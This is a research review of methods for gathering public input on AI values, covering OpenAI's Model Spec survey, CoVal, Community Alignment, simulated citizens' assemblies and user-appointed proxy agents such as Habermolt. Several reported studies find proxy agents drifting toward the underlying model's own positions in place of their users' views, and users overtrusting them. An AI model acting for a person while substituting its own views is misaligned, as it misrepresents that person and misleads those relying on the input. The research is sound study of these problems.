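OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) describes pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller exercise that August, again with about 1,000 participants, living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

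Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, on subjects where the best reply is a matter of opinion. For each request they ranked four replies, explained their choice, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. Three of the replies came from a model prompted to cover different opinions on the ideal answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants didn't read the Model Spec or talk to one another.

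To compare participants' rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other. Some of the agreement could also reflect what the ranker had learned about people from sources other than the document. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules.

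OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model searched for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that made the ranker agree more with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' stated reasons supported them. The researcher saw that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response from a much larger sample.

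The proposals then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, quotes one adopted change. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid content that exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

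This is a modest clarification, and two other proposals would have changed more. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

There may be good reasons for both decisions. Participants judged individual replies and didn't consider what would happen if millions of people could generate targeted propaganda. But the final wording reflects public opinion only as filtered by OpenAI. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so we don't know whether they would think the changes captured what they meant. The exercise measured people's agreement with a document and didn't test a model before and after the change.

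### Reasons behind the rankings

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used a second dataset from the same survey, made up of the criteria that participants had rated or written. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether the model should do or avoid something, and the size showed how much the participant cared, which a vote share does not record.

Hitzig and colleagues were left with about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests after removing unclear and irrelevant material. One request was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants rated evidence from real pilot schemes and arguments on both sides positively, but on average rated taking "a clear, one‑sided stance" negatively. A developer with only the participants' rankings of the four replies would have had to guess these preferences.

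They also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request. When two popular criteria conflict, the shorter version can include only one, so it favours the dominant views among participants.

To test whether the criteria predict preferences, the team generated new replies to 140 of the requests and had 982 people rank them, including 297 who had not taken part before. Individual raters preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores agreed with the average ranking of all raters on about 75% of pairs. People's stated reasons therefore help predict preferences between new replies, but more reliably for the group than for any one person.

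### Community Alignment

People can only choose among the options they are given. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this limits what a developer can learn. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose one of four replies to each.

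One of the replies was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B, the model that played the citizens in the simulated assembly. The researchers chose the other three to cover a range of values. For example, a reply to someone struggling with a loss might appeal to religious faith, offer secular comfort, or balance the two. Most of the requests concerned two dimensions political scientists use to describe how cultures differ. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

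Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In every country, people's preferences were spread around the middle of both dimensions. In English, all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. The rest were more traditional or more focused on security than any model's scores.

The spread among people is somewhat exaggerated because each person saw only about seven requests per dimension, if the requests were divided evenly. With so few, someone who picked at random among the three selected replies would score below 0.35 or above 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the time. But chance can't explain why all 21 models lean in the same direction.

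Making the models' output more random didn't reliably help. When a model generated four replies to a request, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. Asking for "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single prompt raised this to 60%. The models can evidently express traditional values but don't by default, much as GPT-4o could describe a distribution of opinion better than it could sample from one.

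In training experiments, standard methods failed to teach models traditional or security-minded preferences using replies from ordinary sampling, but did much better using replies from the diverse prompt. The researchers therefore used the diverse prompt to build Community Alignment, a separate public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. For 44% of the judgments, the person also explained the choice in writing.

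A list of outcomes also limits what voters can express. If a developer offers only a carbon tax and a rate rise, nobody can vote for a subsidy. The Polis participants could add a missing statement, but no voter, real or simulated, can add a missing outcome when the list of pairs is fixed.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, helps a group of real people write a joint statement, whereas the exercises described so far collected individual judgments. Each person writes down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system selects a draft by applying a voting rule to these predictions, then revises it after participants criticise it.

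Participants preferred the results to statements by human mediators, and groups often moved towards a shared position. The researchers repeated the process as a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative UK sample, and the findings were similar.

The system uses simulation only to predict rankings, and the people concerned then read the result and can object to it. Synthetic citizens usually have nobody to correct them. However, the questions were about public policy, and the statements didn't become training data for a model's values. To use the process for a target utility, a developer would have to ask groups what a model should prefer and then turn their statements into labels.

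### Principles and pairwise votes

Constitutional AI and simulated assemblies produce similar kinds of training data. In both, a language model reads a short text, either a principle or a persona, and then picks one of two options. The result depends on how the model interprets that text.

A principle leaves a lot to interpretation, unlike a vote share of 0.67 for a carbon tax over a rise in interest rates. The public constitution tells the model to choose the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". For that choice, this could mean declining to choose, picking each option half the time, or following the view of most economists. Principles can also conflict, and Huang and colleagues left the model to decide what to do when they did.

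But a vote share doesn't show why people chose the tax. Some may want to cut emissions, while others may have a mortgage and worry about higher interest rates. If the alternative changes to a cut in public spending, the second group may switch sides, and the developer can't predict this from the original votes. Fitted utilities yield a prediction for the new pair, but only on the assumption that people's reasons don't matter.

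Principles are also easier to argue about. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes this case for Constitutional AI in general, contrasting a written list of values with the opaque choices of paid raters. A citizen could read the public constitution and object to a particular line, which would be much harder to do with a long file of vote shares.

I think a more basic difference is that the synthetic citizens in the simulated assembly were asked which outcome they would prefer, while the Polis participants were asked how an AI system should behave. Someone can support a carbon tax and still not want a chatbot to support it. The Polis participants' preference for impartiality and the ratings on universal basic income in *CoVal* both suggest that many people feel this way. Even a perfectly accurate vote on outcomes could therefore give a developer the wrong target.

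A developer can add a third option to each pair, "the model should not take a side", to find out where people would prefer that. If most people choose it for a pair, the developer would need to get the label from another source or leave the pair out. For the remaining pairs, the developer could ask a sample of voters to explain their choice in a sentence. Community Alignment shows that people will provide such explanations in large numbers.

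It also weakens the argument that only simulation can supply enough votes. Its 233,319 comparisons are about three times the number of votes in the simulated assembly, and the 38,252 votes on Polis are about half that number. Comparing two chatbot replies probably takes longer than comparing two one-line outcomes, so the same effort might produce more comparisons if people were given a list of outcomes.

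### Weaknesses of real input

The people asked have not always been representative of the wider population. The company that recruited the Polis participants couldn't balance the sample by race. The organisers also excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot participants without that knowledge had given unusable answers. At the time, 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the rule may have excluded a large part of the population. OpenAI's requirement that participants read English has a similar effect in countries where mostly educated people can read it.

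A global sample can also include too few people from each country to represent any of them. A third of OpenAI's roughly 1,000 participants were in the United States, which left an average of about 37 in each of the other 18 countries. The Polis exercise covered only Americans, and Huang and colleagues warn that other publics might write a different constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project has since run Global Dialogues, a series of surveys on AI with participants from many countries. Meta's samples are unusual in being large enough to describe five countries separately.

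Participation was uneven too. Each Polis participant voted on about 38 statements on average, compared with the 275 that remained, and statements submitted late could get votes only from people who took part afterwards. Nobody voted on the finished constitution as a whole.

Participants often weren't asked the hardest questions, which are about trade-offs. They could approve both helpfulness and harmlessness without saying which should take priority when the two conflict, and OpenAI didn't ask people in its survey to weigh adults' access to erotica against children's safety. High agreement on separate principles is therefore weak evidence of agreement on trade-offs, which make up most of a list of paired outcomes.

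Organisers influenced every result through their choices. They wrote the seed statements or selected the requests, decided what counted as irrelevant, set the cut-off and rewrote people's words. The Polis organisers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot couldn't do that. A current model with access to email could, so the same statement might now belong in the constitution. Language models also wrote the replies that OpenAI's participants ranked and helped to filter the criteria in *CoVal*, so even these human data were partly shaped by models.

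Much of the work comes after the survey. Two people independently split the Polis statements into separate ideas, then either three other people or the same two merged duplicates. They settled disagreements by discussion. Asking people to vote on pairs of outcomes would avoid most of this labour, because their answers would not need rewriting.

Two of the exercises gave people and models the same material. Meta compared people's choices with the replies of 21 models, and OpenAI compared people's rankings with those of GPT-5. But the models gave their default responses or applied a rulebook, so neither comparison shows how well synthetic citizens would have predicted the participants' answers. A developer could test this by giving a simulator the profiles of Community Alignment's contributors and comparing its choices with theirs.

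| Source | Who answered | Discussion | Output | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | None, only votes on one another's statements | Constitution with 95 ideas | Trained an experimental model |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | None | Rankings of replies, with reasons | Reworded the Model Spec |
| Hitzig and colleagues | The same people, plus 297 new raters | None | About 15,000 rated criteria | Scored existing models |
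| Zhang and colleagues | People in five countries, 15,000 of them in the survey | None | 233,319 comparisons of replies | Public training data |
| Habermas Machine | UK participants | In writing, through an AI mediator | Group statements on public policy | None in setting a model's values |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Simulated US adults | None | 12,746 vote shares on outcomes | Trained a small model |
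| Castricato and colleagues | 1,586 simulated US adults | None | 317,200 preference pairs | Data for training and testing models |

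## Would an accurate simulation count as the public's say?

Suppose a simulator could correctly predict how every American adult would choose between a carbon tax and a rise in interest rates. The predicted split would be excellent evidence of what the public prefers. But the public wouldn't have decided anything, because nobody would have agreed to let a model answer for them, had a chance to reconsider or been able to object to the result. How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the prediction and describes its source.

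### What a perfect prediction leaves out

Voters would hardly accept a model's prediction in place of an election, even if it got every ballot right and saved the government the cost of polling day. Lazar and Manuali (2024) help explain why in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. They identify six values that democratic procedures serve and, setting aside doubts about accuracy, ask how well AI proxies would serve those values.

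One of these values is authorisation. Voters give power to those who act for them and can later take it away. A correct guess about someone's vote gives nobody that power. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, likewise acknowledge that knowing what someone would prefer falls far short of a mandate to act for them.

Democratic procedures also let people change their minds. A proxy built from a survey only reflects its owner's opinions on the day of the survey. A perfect simulator could presumably predict how those opinions would change after a discussion, but Lazar and Manuali argue that meeting opponents, seeing the matter from their side and moving towards them is valuable in itself. A real bus driver who opposes the carbon tax would still oppose it after the driver's simulated counterpart came to accept it.

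The losing side also needs a reason to accept the result. Anyone can follow a count of simulated votes, but nobody can inspect how a language model produced them. Perfect accuracy would weaken this objection if the losers could verify it, but verifying it would require asking real people.

Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* adds that taking part in politics shapes citizens as well as producing decisions. It cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought juries were slower than judges and more prone to legal error, but valued them because they taught jurors responsibility. This is a good argument against simulating a citizens' assembly, but a weaker one against simulating a survey, because judging 50 pairs of outcomes alone on a website probably doesn't teach anyone much about self-government.

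*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that the people a simulation portrays should help choose the scenarios, whose behaviour to model and which outcomes to measure, because feedback on a finished simulation isn't enough. Before the results inform a policy, it says, the people affected should also receive them in plain language, learn what the model can't capture and have a formal way to contest the interpretation. The simulated assembly offered none of this, and the people behind its census records had no way to object when the instructions ruled out moderate Republicans.

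### Polls have no mandate either

A developer who rejects simulated votes still has to train the model on something, and the alternative may be the unexamined choices of a few employees. An accurate estimate of public opinion is clearly better. Even Cosmos Institute accepts that a procedure drawing as fully as possible on citizens' views usually improves on the status quo. Lazar and Manuali concede that equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses force than when a company sets conversational norms for a chatbot. This may not hold for a target utility, which can include exchange rates between lives and could guide systems that take actions as well as converse.

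Governments and companies routinely use opinion polls without anyone's mandate. A poll of 1,000 people stands in for millions of others who never agreed to it. A perfect simulation would be no worse for someone outside the sample, so everyone's consent can't be a requirement.

But the 1,000 respondents agreed to answer. They could have refused, said they didn't know or complained that the question was silly, and each opinion in the total belongs to somebody. Big Muddy Blog's *what is a public opinion poll without the public* (2026) quotes an account of an Axios story about "findings" that most people trusted their doctors and nurses. An editor's note later explained that the figures came from a simulation by Aaru, a start-up. Even if the percentage was right, readers had reason to think it came from asking people. Critics quoted in Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* warn that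 such simulations can influence public opinion instead of reporting it. Real polls can influence opinion too, but they start with opinions that real people expressed.

A poll also normally informs a decision that somebody else makes and has to defend. In the simulated assembly, the vote shares directly became training labels, which makes it easy to forget that the developer decided to use them. A developer could accurately say "we chose this target, using an estimate of what Americans think", but not "Americans chose this target". *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* goes further in its ethics statement, citing its results as a reason not to let simulated participants stand in for a public in policy decisions. However, those results come from simulations that failed, so they don't settle what an accurate one would be worth.

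### Delegates and trustees

Even a perfect simulator needs instructions about what to predict. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as the people they represent would vote, from trustees, who vote for what they judge to be best for those people. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them.

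In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models play both delegate and trustee. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 varied Americans, and four models then voted on their behalf on two sets of policies. One set covered topics on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, and the other covered contested topics, including immigration and the minimum wage.

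As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it scored how well a yes and a no would serve that person, from 0 to 100. In the simpler of two versions, it gave each option a short-term and a long-term score, and the vote went to the option with the higher value of

(1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score

where w is the weight on the long term. Suppose a model scores the carbon tax at 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term for the bus driver, and scores rejecting the tax at 60 and 50. His trustee opposes the tax if w is below 0.4 and supports it if w is above 0.4, so whoever sets w decides his vote.

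The table shows how often votes on contested policies matched the model's position when it is given no biography. The trustees here give most weight to the long term.

| Votes cast | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| By Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| By Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| By GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| By GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| For Republicans, all models | 19% | 62% |
| For Independents, all models | 78% | 81% |
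| For Democrats, all models | 92% | 86% |

On average, 59% of delegates and 92% of trustees voted for more immigration. The simulated Republicans' votes changed most, so an assembly of trustees would lose much of its disagreement. Votes cast on behalf of people earning under $50,000 also moved further towards the model's position than those cast on behalf of people earning over $100,000.

On most of the settled issues, trustees agreed with experts more than delegates did. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off in which trustees are better informed on settled issues but more biased on contested ones.

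But both results could arise from trustees drifting towards the model's own position. Without a biography, every model's position already matched the experts' on every settled issue, so this drift would look like following the evidence. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need an issue on which the model's own position contradicts the experts'. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them whether a trustee had served their interests.

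The citizens in the simulated assembly were meant to act as delegates, who express the views of the people they represent, since the simulator's instructions were to include each citizen's personal biases. A developer who wants the considered judgment of a real assembly might instead simulate trustees, who use their own judgment. But voters couldn't remove a simulated trustee for judging badly, as they can an elected one, because they would never have heard of it.

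### Habermolt

An agent appointed by a real person has some of what a simulation lacks. Low, Duys and colleagues built Habermolt, a public website for such agents. According to their technical report, *Habermolt*, the site had hosted 159 agents and 140 deliberations by May 2026.

Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those where it judges its notes sufficient, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. It can read the other agents' opinions and propose a statement for the whole group. All the agents rank the proposed statements, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner. A statement that beats every other one head-to-head always wins. Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user the recent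 action that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

This design addresses several of the objections to simulation, because users give their consent, can correct their agent and can change their minds. Yet of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check when the outcome won't change anything. Correcting the notes also affects only future opinions, so an agent that has already submitted many opinions can leave many mistakes in place.

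Some results suggest that the agents needed checking. The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

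Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who gave those interviews may already have had more distinctive views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users agree. Still, one would expect this pattern if the model filled gaps in its notes with its own views. Low and Duys warn that an agent whose user never returns ends up reflecting the company that built the underlying model.

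A separate problem is that the group statements are vague. Two AI judges rated Habermolt's method best of ten at representing the agents' views, but gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A developer can't tell from a vague statement, even one that every agent can accept, whether to prefer the carbon tax or the rate rise.

Low and Duys want agents to represent people who would otherwise be absent because convening them costs too much, not to replace those who already take part. This is a reasonable aim, but an absent person gains a say only if the agent expresses that person's views and not the model's.

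### Augmented democracy

In 2018, before current language models existed, César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which each citizen would have a personal software agent to vote for them. Parties offer voters bundles of policies, and few voters like everything in a bundle. The agent could choose policy by policy, so the citizen would not have to study them all.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests whether models can predict such choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six models on half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half, using facts such as age, education, region and political orientation.

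The reported accuracies ranged from about 69% for Falcon 7B to 77% for LLaMA-2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were usually more accurate than a rule under which left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's. They also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do, with 65% to 77% accuracy. However, the rule does not account for how popular each proposal is. A model can learn that from the training half, so part of its advantage may have little to do with the individual voter.

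The predictions also helped to estimate the whole group's preferences from a small sample. Answers from 5% of the volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were in the full group. Adding a model's predictions for other volunteers raised this to about 75%. All six models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education, so voters in these groups would have to correct their agents the most.

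These agents are less personal than the idea suggests, because the volunteers in the test half supplied demographic facts but none of their own policy choices. Two people with the same facts would get the same prediction. At 77% accuracy, an agent voting on 100 pairs would choose differently from its owner on about 23 of them, and the owner would have to go through the list to find out which.

### Trusting an agent you helped to build

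One remedy is to let people shape their agent and test it before they authorise it. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK, using questions about household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from their survey answers. In an interview of about an hour, the participant corrected the description, compared the agent's answers with their own on three scenarios, and had the agent updated where the answers clearly differed. Afterwards, participants and agents separately answered questions about new scenarios.

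Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. On the new scenarios, however, some agents took the same side as their owner every time, while others nearly always took a different one. Agents never chose the neutral answer, though people sometimes did. One proposal was to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the owner against. No owner could have noticed this pattern by looking only at their own agent.

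Fell calls this kind of participation an "overtrust engine". Participants had mostly seen their agent succeed, because they had fixed its failures during the interview, and people tend to value what they helped to make. They may also accept general statements as personal ones, as readers of horoscopes do. These explanations are plausible. Trust did exceed the agents' measured accuracy, but the study can't show that participation was the cause, because it had no comparison group whose members received a finished agent without helping to build it. Some mismatches may also reflect people's unsettled views on an unfamiliar subject.

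Overtrust weakens the case for treating authorised agents as public input, because people can't give informed permission if they misjudge what their agent will say for them. Before asking for permission, a developer could show each person how their agent scored on questions it hadn't seen and how its errors compared with other agents'. The permission would also have to cover training a model's preferences, which is different from letting an agent choose an energy tariff.

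Fell's participants wanted their agents to advise at first and to act only with explicit approval. For a target utility, each person would read the agent's proposed vote on a pair and then confirm or change it. The final vote would be a real person's, but it might not be independent, since some of Fell's participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds to match it.
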